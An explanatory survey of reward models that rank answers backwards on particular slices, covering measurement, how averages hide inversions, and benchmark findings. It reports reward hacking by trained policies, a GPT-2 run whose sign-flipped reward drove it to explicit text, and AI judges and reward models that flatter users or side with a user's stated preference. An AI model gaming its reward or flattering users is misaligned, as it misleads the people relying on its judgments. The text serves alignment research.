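# Reward models that are inverted within particular subdomains

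## What is a reward model, and when is it inverted on a slice?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how a person would judge that response. In robotics, the input is an instruction and a recording of what the robot did. Developers use reward models in place of human judges when training AI systems because training requires far more judgments than people can supply.

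A reward model can agree with people on most inputs and still tend to score worse answers higher on one recognisable part of them, such as a topic, a dialect or a kind of error. That part is an inverted slice, and any procedure that selects for high scores will tend to collect worse answers there.

### From comparisons to a score

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers rely on data about what people choose because nobody knows how to write down human preferences as a formula. A worker sees a prompt with two or more responses and picks the best one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed workers four responses at a time in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study built on the language model GPT-2. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons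 were almost as useful in synthetic tests.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training runs this in the other direction. The choices are known and the strengths are not, so the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is the Bradley–Terry loss:

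loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected answer a 1. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. The correction to the gap is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so it is also larger in the second case (0.73 compared with 0.27). Training makes tens of thousands of these corrections to turn the recorded choices into a scoring function.

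The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves every comparison between responses to the same prompt unchanged. A chemistry answer that scores 7 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 5. This kind of reward model learns an order among responses to one prompt, and that order can be backwards.

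### From a score to a policy

The model that learns from the reward, or whose outputs the reward selects, is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. Left alone, this drifts into strange text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty. The policy π is trained to maximise

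average reward − β × KL(π, base policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it started. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues the penalty kept the policy in the region where the reward model was still valid, and it also kept the text coherent, since the workers were judging only style. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. (The ideal solution reweights the base policy's outputs by exp(reward/β), an operation known as the tilt.)

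The alternative, best-of-N, involves no training. The policy draws N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect scorer picks the 0.90 response. A scorer that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, so the average quality is about 0.74. If we extend the example to a scorer that ranks the four backwards, it picks the 0.68 response every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

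### Three measures of inversion

A slice is a part of the input space that someone can describe or detect without first knowing where the reward model errs. Without this condition, "the pairs it gets wrong" would count as a slice, and the model's accuracy on it would be zero by construction. There are three common definitions of inversion on a slice, and the choice between them depends on what kind of labels exist.

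With labelled pairs, the measure is pairwise accuracy. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model is inverted on the slice if its accuracy there is reliably below 0.5. *Position* (2026), a paper about reward models for robots, uses essentially the same scale, on which a value near 0 means the model reverses nearly every human preference.

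When the data consists of successes and failures rather than pairs, the measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn success scores above a randomly drawn failure, and inversion means a value reliably below 0.5. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) reports a robot reward model with an AUROC of 0.813 overall but 0.372 when the failures were executions that handled the wrong object. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores can change an AUROC that pools several prompts, even though it doesn't affect comparisons within that prompt. AUROC can safely be read as a measure of ranking when all the executions answer the same instruction, as they did in that experiment.

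If each response has a graded true score, one can test for inversion with the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg computes it by subtracting the prompt's average from each learned score and each true score, then correlating the two sets of deviations. A reliably negative value marks an inverted slice. An ordinary correlation over all responses is less useful because it also rises when the learned score tracks which prompts get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. In Landesberg's benchmark, where a language model did the scoring, the overall correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was weak but positive, at 0.27.

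These measures can disagree. For example, five answers to one prompt might have true qualities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and learned scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. Six of the ten pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 60%. The within-prompt correlation is about −0.48, because the best answer by far gets the lowest score. Best-of-five returns the answer with true quality 3, slightly worse than a random pick, which averages 3.2. Whether this prompt counts as inverted depends on whether small and large mistakes should weigh the same, so anyone reporting an inversion has to state which measure they used.

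The evidence for inversion also has to rule out luck. Guessing on 20 pairs gives an accuracy of 40% or lower about a quarter of the time; on 200 pairs, it does so about three times in a thousand. "Reliably" therefore means that the whole confidence interval lies below chance. The interval should allow for the fact that a reward model tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together, which Landesberg handles by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses. If someone found the slice by searching for low accuracy, the accuracy has to stay low on fresh data.

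The accuracy expected from guessing depends on how many responses are compared. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Several of the highest-ranked reward models scored between 35% and 45% on its test of precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), which is below 50% but still better than guessing. A score below 25% does not establish an inversion either. *RMGAP* (2026), which reports both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy, calls best-of-N stricter because a single misranked response fails the whole item. If the correct answer always came second out of four, best-of-four accuracy would be zero, but pairwise accuracy would be 67%.

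### What does not count as an inversion

Random error pulls accuracy toward chance but not below it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a direct test in which experimenters trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a growing share of the pairs. One model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information, and did not fall below it. But the scores of a model trained on pure noise still tended to rise with response length, so even that model could plausibly be inverted on a slice where people favour short answers.

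Reward models are more often weak on a slice than inverted on it, and weakness is easy to mistake for inversion. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with human votes on pairs that had a clear winner. The publicly available model picked the human winner in 71% of 120 mathematics pairs but only 57% of 195 coding pairs, with a rough 95% interval of 50% to 64% for coding. It would give a poor signal for training a coding assistant, but the signal would still lean toward the answers people chose.

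A bias changes how a reward model ranks two answers only when it outweighs everything else that affects their scores. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to the longer of two answers. If the shorter answer is better by two points, the model still ranks it first, but if it is better by only 0.3, the model ranks the longer one first. Across most topics, this lowers accuracy slightly. On a slice where the shorter answer is usually better by less than half a point, the same bias produces an inversion. Evidence that a reward model has a length bias therefore does not establish that it is inverted on questions that need a one-line answer.

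Reward hacking is defined by what happens to a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) says it occurs when the learned reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the learned reward drives the true reward below the base policy's level. An inverted slice is a property of the reward model, so anyone with labelled pairs can measure it before training a policy. Either can occur without the other. A policy may find high-scoring gibberish unlike anything in a known slice, and an inverted slice may do no harm because the policy never produces the responses it covers.

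Laidlaw and colleagues also consider a reward that is the true reward multiplied by −1. Optimising it makes things worse, but they argue that this is hardly hacking, since such a reward was never a reasonable proxy. A partly inverted reward model can pass their test for a reasonable proxy overall, while behaving more like the negated reward on the slice.

### A reward flipped everywhere

The fully negated case has happened in practice. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue text with positive sentiment, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model optimized for negative sentiment while its language stayed natural. Because workers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model quickly learned to write only those, even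 after innocent openings. The output made it obvious that something had gone badly wrong, but the researchers were asleep and the run finished before they noticed. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to halt training.

A partial inversion is harder to notice than a full one. Training works as intended on most prompts because they lie outside the slice, so a developer who reads a sample of outputs will mostly see improvement. Outputs inside the slice need not look odd either. The penalty keeps them close to ordinary text, and the winning answer may be competent but have the wrong content, like a robot that smoothly opens the drawer next to the one it was told to open. To spot the problem, a reader has to look inside the slice and know the right answer. Routine testing may not help much, because flipping the scores on a small slice barely changes overall accuracy. By comparison,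 flipping every score of a reward model with 75% accuracy lowers its accuracy to 25%, which is easy to notice.

### Inverted relative to whose judgment?

Calling a reward model inverted assumes there is a correct order to compare its ranking against. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining accuracy against a "ground truth reward" that the preference data supposedly reflects. In practice, somebody has to supply that reward, and people disagree about what it should be.

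The GPT-2 experiments also ran into this. For summaries of Reddit posts, the hired workers preferred the trained model's output to human-written summaries 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that workers in a hurry were selecting whatever had been copied. On pairs that set a copied summary against a good paraphrase, a reward model fitted to those workers would be accurate by the workers' standard and quite possibly inverted by the researchers'. People within each group also disagree with one another. Given four summaries or continuations, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would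 give 25%.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats preference labels as samples from a population of annotators. On that view, "the human preference" on a pair of responses is a proportion. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a reward model that ranks A first has the order wrong for the other 30%. If those annotators share a dialect or a religion, the model may be inverted for them across a whole topic.

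Mechanical checks avoid this disagreement by measuring something narrower. In Luo and colleagues' simulator, success means that the middle drawer is open by at least 54 millimetres. This criterion doesn't depend on any annotator's taste, but it also leaves out everything else a person might care about, such as what the robot knocked over on the way. A claim of inversion is complete only if it specifies the reference, such as the votes of hired annotators, the judgment of experts, the answer key to a mathematics problem or the state of a simulator.

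## How can high overall accuracy hide an inverted slice?

Overall accuracy is an average, and a small slice has little influence on an average. If slice i makes up a share wᵢ of the labelled pairs and the reward model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Suppose a reward model ranks pairs with 90% accuracy on 95% of the data, but with only 20% accuracy on the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865, or 86.5%. A model with 90% accuracy everywhere would score only 3.5 points higher. Differences of that size are ordinary. In the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published, three points separate the fifth-ranked model from the tenth. A reader who saw only the 86.5% would therefore have no reason to suspect that the model gets four out of five pairs wrong on some topic.

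Overall accuracy only loosely limits how badly a model can do on a slice. A model with 90% overall accuracy could rank every pair backwards on a tenth of the data, or do slightly worse than chance on nearly a fifth, if it made no mistakes elsewhere.

The test set usually has enough data to reveal the inversion. In a test set of 2,000 pairs, the 5% slice contains 100 pairs, of which the model gets about 20 right. Scoring those pairs separately would reveal the inversion, because guessing would almost never do that badly. Inversions in smaller slices are harder to detect. A slice with 1% of the pairs and the same 20% accuracy lowers overall accuracy by 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of error on 2,000 pairs (about ±1.3 points).

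Overall accuracy can even rise while a slice becomes inverted. If a new version of the model improves from 88% to 90% on 95% of the data and falls from 60% to 40% on the other 5%, its overall accuracy rises by 0.9 points. A developer who keeps whichever version has the higher overall accuracy would keep the one with the inverted slice.

The weights in the formula also depend on who assembled the test. RewardBench 2 averages its six domains equally, so its 102 prompts with several correct answers count for as much as its 495 prompts about staying on topic. A slice that makes up 5% of a benchmark might make up half of the questions students ask a tutoring product, and the reward model in the example would then rank only 55% of pairs correctly.

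### Easy failures and hard failures

The same thing happens to AUROC when failures come in two kinds. AUROC is an average over all pairs of one success and one failure, and each pair contains a failure of one kind or the other. Luo and colleagues write the resulting identity for their robot executions. In general form it is

A = λ × A(success vs kind 1) + (1 − λ) × A(success vs kind 2),

where λ is the share of failures that belong to kind 1.

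Let kind 1 be hard failures, such as opening the wrong drawer, and kind 2 be easy ones, such as never reaching a drawer. Suppose one failure in five is hard, and the reward model's AUROC is 0.30 against hard failures and 0.95 against easy ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82, which looks respectable, but the easy failures contribute 0.76 of it. Even a reward model that scored every hard failure above every success would reach 0.80 if it scored every easy failure below every success. This is how the robot reward model described earlier could look accurate overall while tending to rank wrong-object failures above successes.

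The total also depends on the policy that produced the executions. Suppose the policy starts with 100 hard failures and 400 easy ones, and training turns 300 of the easy failures into successes. Hard failures then make up half of the remaining failures. If the two component values stay the same, the total falls to 0.625, even though the reward model has not changed. Testing on an unskilled policy's failures can therefore make the reward model look much better than it is.

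### Hidden stratification

Medical imaging researchers call the general problem "hidden stratification". Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term for data that contains unrecognised subsets which may affect a model's performance. They started from the fact that a diagnostic label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually different conditions, so a test that has only the broad label can't show how a model does on each of them.

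Their most troubling example is a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays, which had an overall AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the cases it missed noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the test images were relabelled to record whether a drain was present, the AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients with a drain, who were already being treated, made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases and so dominated the overall figure. The classifier was weakest on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

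A hip-fracture detector from the same study had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Neither model was inverted on the groups examined, but a high average can hide an inverted group in the same way that it hid the weak groups here.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps by grouping medical images by their visual features. Accuracy was below 60% on some groups of chest X-rays and around 90% on most. Grouping by recorded details such as sex and age did not reveal accuracies this low. In one group of skin lesion photographs, with 721 benign and 17 malignant cases, the classifier was right only 5% of the time.

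The 5% accuracy does not necessarily mean that the classifier's ranking was inverted. With so few malignant cases, accuracy can be that low only if the classifier labeled nearly all the benign lesions malignant. It might still have scored the 17 malignant lesions above all the benign ones, in which case its ranking would be correct and only its cut-off wrong. For a reward model, the ranking is what matters, so low accuracy on yes-or-no classifications does not establish that a slice is inverted.

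### Pooling answers to different prompts

Comparing scores across prompts can also hide an inversion. Suppose two prompts have two answers each, with true scores of 1 and 2 for the first prompt and 8 and 9 for the second. The reward model scores the first pair 2 and 1, and the second pair 9 and 8. It ranks both pairs backwards, so the correlation within each prompt is −1, but the correlation over all four answers is 0.96.

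To see why, we can separate the differences between prompts from the differences within them. The sum of squared distances from the mean is 50 for both the true scores and the learned scores, so the denominator of the correlation is 50. In both sets, the second prompt's answers score much higher than the first's, which contributes +49 to the numerator. The reversed order within the prompts contributes −1, so the correlation is 48/50. If the prompts differ a lot and the answers to each prompt differ only a little, the order of those answers hardly affects the correlation.

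Real scores can have this structure too. In the 5,000-prompt benchmark that Landesberg analysed, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the scores from the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. The judge's overall correlation of 0.47 was therefore a poor measure of how well it could choose between answers. When it chose among four answers, it achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

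The judge did poorly partly because it used only about 20 distinct scores, which left two-thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, Landesberg also had it compare the answers side by side, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. The judge was therefore weak, not inverted, but an overall correlation of 0.47 would have been just as compatible with an inversion.

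Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A policy also chooses only among answers to the prompt it is given. Best-of-N, for example, compares answers to a single prompt. Adding a constant c to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty either. That policy gives each answer a probability equal to its base probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt. The constant multiplies both the numerator and the sum by exp(c/β), so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this fact to group reward functions into classes that lead to the same optimal policy.

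In the example with four answers, suppose β is 1 and the base policy is equally likely to give either answer to each prompt. The optimal policy then gives the worse answer 73% of the time on both prompts. This happens even though the reward model correctly scored one prompt's answers above the other's. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but adding a constant to one prompt's scores still doesn't change the average direction of the updates.

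### Benchmark accuracy and training results

Several groups have found that a reward model's overall accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. This is what we would expect if overall accuracy hides inverted slices, but none of the groups tested whether such slices were responsible, and some found other explanations.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same language model, randomly flipping the labels on different shares of the training pairs. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. More accurate substitutes generally produced better policies, but substitutes with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

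High overall accuracy can hide an inverted slice partly because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, training will be slow no matter how accurately the model ranks them. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores.

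To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label training data for five new ones, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own outputs. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against each. The policy trained on the perfectly accurate scores improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate ones. Accuracy on answers from other models, which is what a benchmark typically measures, correlated at −0.51 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. The variance of the scores correlated at 0.83, and a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94.

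The relationship's negative sign deserves little weight, because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that works badly for training, and they note that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models. They also found that accurate models are usually less prone to reward hacking when training runs longer.

A second proof in the paper shows that a reward model with almost no accuracy can still train a policy quickly. For example, a reward model might score the best of ten answers far above the rest and rank the other nine backwards. It gets 9 of the 45 pairs right, or 20%, the same as on the inverted slice at the start of this section. But a policy trained on it would learn to give the best answer. Pairwise accuracy well below chance is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will do on a slice. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss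 and colleagues (2026) similarly object that ranking accuracy treats every misranking as equally harmful. They propose versions that weight mistakes by the damage they do in training.

Nearly constant scores also occur in practice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was highly accurate on a fixed test set. The researchers examined eight groups of four answers from late in training, and in every group the judge gave all four almost the same reward. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores and produced a better policy.

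RewardBench 2 concludes that a good score on its benchmark is necessary for strong training but not sufficient. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly 60. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different starting models, or when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. The researchers advise copying the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model and retraining it for one's own policy instead of using it as it is.

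The starkest comparison comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*. They studied judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

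Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same smaller model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's performance collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge. With Qwen3-14B, its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and general ability rose from 53.9 to 59.1.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to judges being right for the wrong reasons. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. When RRM-32B picked the right answer on HelpSteer3, its reasoning failed to match the reference 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the judges they trained policies with, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's performance (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark), while a score that required both the right choice and the right reasoning correlated at 0.92 or higher. The comparison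 puts accuracy at a slight disadvantage, because there were few judges and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which is too little variation to predict much.

Wrong reasons could well produce inverted slices, as with the length bias described earlier. But Lai and colleagues did not break down accuracy by slice, so their result is equally compatible with a judge that was merely unreliable in many places. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily mean a better policy. Its results point to a general bias, since training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model mostly made answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

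Better benchmarks may close some of the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both PPO and best-of-N results than other benchmarks' scores do.

For best-of-N, ordinary accuracy is already a useful guide. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, because the method uses only the top-ranked answer, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. There is also good evidence that accuracy predicts results for imperfect reward models. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven test suites, and the correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome quality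 was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

But these correlations are between averages. If a developer used the reward model with 86.5% overall accuracy to choose between two candidate answers, the average answer would improve, and the model's good benchmark score would be justified. On the inverted slice, however, the model would pick the worse answer 80% of the time.

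## Where have reward models been found to rank answers backwards?

Researchers have found reward models ranking answers backwards on several kinds of input, most clearly when the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. Many similar-sounding findings are weaker evidence of inversion. Some show that reward models favour a feature, such as jargon, that people on average dislike. This reverses a ranking only when the feature outweighs the other differences between the answers. Others show that accuracy is lower for a certain dialect or task, or that scores favour one group's opinions on questions with no right answer.

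### When the wrong answer looks better

The best evidence comes from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that separates correctness from style. It contains 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with one right and one wrong answer. The language model GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't find the right one just by recognising the better writer. For general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into good answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, the researchers generated many answers to each problem and used answer keys and automatic tests to find one right and one wrong. For safety, the right answer refuses a harmful request but helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

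Every answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the benchmark's three hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The right answer is more elaborate in the three easy ones, and the styles match in the other three.

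In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

The top-ranked of nearly 40 reward models in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 46.6% on the hard pairs. That looks like a model that is merely confused by style, but the figure is an average of very different results:

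| Domain | Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 33.9% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Mathematics | 28.4% | 65.9% | 87.6% |
| Code | 30.7% | 56.9% | 75.9% |
| Safety: harmless requests | 89.6% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Safety: harmful requests | 97.2% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Overall | 46.6% | 74.7% | 89.0% |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the overall score gives the four domains equal weight. Without safety, where one answer refuses and the other complies, the hard average would be 31%. Luck can't explain results this low, because even in general knowledge, the smallest domain with 129 prompts, the 95% interval for hard accuracy runs from about 26% to 42% when we count each prompt only once.

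Most of the other models had the same problem. Of the 20 highest-ranked, 18 scored below 50% on the hard general-knowledge pairs. The lowest-scoring, a reward model built on Mistral, got 10.8% of the hard pairs right and 93.4% of the easy ones.

Different models are inverted on different kinds of pairs. InternLM2-20B-reward got 67.4% of the hard mathematics pairs right but only 23.7% of the hard general-knowledge pairs. A model trained on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons got 64.7% of the hard mathematics pairs right but only 38.0% of the easy ones, in which the right answer was more elaborate.

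In mathematics, the Skywork model is inverted only on the pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Over all nine comparisons per problem, it was right 60.6% of the time, so it is not inverted on the topic as a whole. The effect on training therefore depends on how often a policy's wrong answers are more elaborate than its right ones, which RM-Bench does not measure.

The benchmark also ranks answers by correctness, and people don't always prefer the correct answer. On general knowledge, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or word fragments), while the detailed wrong ones average more than 400. Some readers might prefer a detailed answer with one small error to a single correct sentence. This objection is much weaker in mathematics and code, where a wrong answer is usually useless however well formatted it is.

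Limited evidence suggests that the hard score matters in training. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models and the policies that other researchers had trained with them. Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy on general knowledge received ratings that depended less on style, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

### An inversion that style does not explain

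One model in the full RM-Bench results was inverted on harmful requests even when both answers had the same style. It scored the refusal higher in only 29.8% of those same-style pairs. The model is a language model from the Allen Institute for AI whose own probabilities serve as the reward. It was trained on 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. On harmless requests that sound alarming, it was right 94.3% of the time. A general tendency to score compliance above refusal would account for both numbers.

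A reward model can rank answers badly in one subdomain and very well in a neighbouring one. Someone who tested this model only on the harmless requests would conclude that it handles sensitive topics very well. But whether it is inverted depends on which answers count as correct. The benchmark treats refusal as correct, while the Arena users whose votes trained the model may well have preferred an answer.

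### Newer results on style

The 2024 scores are now out of date, and the newer ones that bear on this question are only partly comparable. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models before trying to correct their biases. It used the hard pairs from RM-Bench and a second set built from Chatbot Arena votes, in which users had voted against the answer with the stylistic advantage.

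| Reward model | RM-Bench hard pairs | Arena pairs where style and vote conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

Most of the apparent progress since 2024 in the RM-Bench column is probably an effect of averaging. InternLM2-7B and RM-Mistral-7B also appear in the 2024 results, with hard scores of 45.1% and 34.9%. Weighting those results by the number of prompts in each domain, instead of weighting the domains equally, raises the scores to roughly 58% and 43%, close to the newer figures. Four of the five models date from 2024. The fifth is newer and has the highest score, but it is also the smallest, so we can't tell from the table how the strongest current reward models do on the hard pairs.

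Four of the five models score far below chance on the Arena pairs, including the one that did best on RM-Bench. This is stronger evidence than RM-Bench provides in one respect, because real users wrote the prompts and cast the votes. But the pairs were chosen by how the vote went, which can penalize a model for agreeing with most people. Suppose 70% of users would prefer the more elaborate of two answers, and a reward model ranks it first. An Arena comparison normally has only one vote, and if it came from someone in the other 30%, the pair enters the test set and the model is marked wrong. If people usually like elaborate answers, a set made up of votes against them will contain many such pairs, and even a very good model could score below 50%.

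This probably doesn't account for everything, since InternLM2-7B reached 50.7% on the same pairs. Several votes per pair would show how much of the result is real. RM-Bench avoids the problem because its labels come from checking the answers.

RewardBench 2 adds no clear case of inversion, since the low scores on precise instructions described earlier are still better than guessing.

### When the user states a preference

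Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, and a sentence in the prompt can push the accuracy of some of them below chance. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on pairs of answers from four public preference datasets covering creative writing, instruction following, code and truthfulness. The researchers added a line to the prompt in which the user names a favourite answer and asks whether the judge agrees. The line was meant to pull the judge away from the answer that the dataset labels as better.

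Eight of the nine judges then agreed with the labels less than half the time. Qwen2.5-7B was lowest, at 24% overall and only 12% on creative writing. The ninth judge, GPT-4o, agreed 58.5% of the time. Each average comes from 200 judgments, so the margin of error is six or seven points. The four lowest judges, at 24% to 31.5%, are clearly below chance. The other four, at 42.5% to 46%, are too close to 50% to count as inverted, especially when a study tests nine models at once.

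With the same kind of line in the prompt, the judges did better on multiple-choice questions with factual answers. Their accuracy ranged from about 50% to 89%, far above chance for that many options. So the inversion appears where the evidence for the labelled answer is weaker and the user's opinion can more easily change the judges' choice.

Siding with the user may also not always be an error here. If someone asks which of two poems is better and says they like the second, their judgment may be more relevant than the dataset's label. On a coding question, though, the user's opinion shouldn't change which program works. The judges did somewhat better on code, scoring from 32% to 78%, but four of the nine were still below 50%.

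The other below-chance result of this kind comes from the robot reward model described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.372 when the failures involved the wrong object. A simulator's check supplied the correct labels, so they don't depend on taste.

### Features that models reward and people dislike

A different way to look for backwards preferences is to change one feature of an answer and compare the model's reaction with people's. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features that are common in machine-written text:

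- length, meaning extra words that add nothing
- structure, meaning lists where prose would do
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers prepared 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much of that feature they contained. They chose questions to suit the feature. Questions for sycophancy contained an opinion the model could flatter, such as that modern art is lazy, and questions for vagueness asked about scientific research, where a vague answer is a fault. Three people judged each pair, and the answer most of them chose counted as preferred. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and had three commercial language models choose between the answers.

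The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure. The average across all five features was 39.4%.

A model's strong preference for a feature is evidence of a backwards preference only if people want the opposite. The models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but the figure for structure is low because people mostly favoured that version too.

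On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs because they often chose it on different pairs. The three commercial judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed correlations between how much of a feature an answer has and whether it wins. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was slightly negative for people's choices (−0.12) and moderately positive for a reward model's (+0.36). People's preferences varied by feature, however, and they did favour lists.

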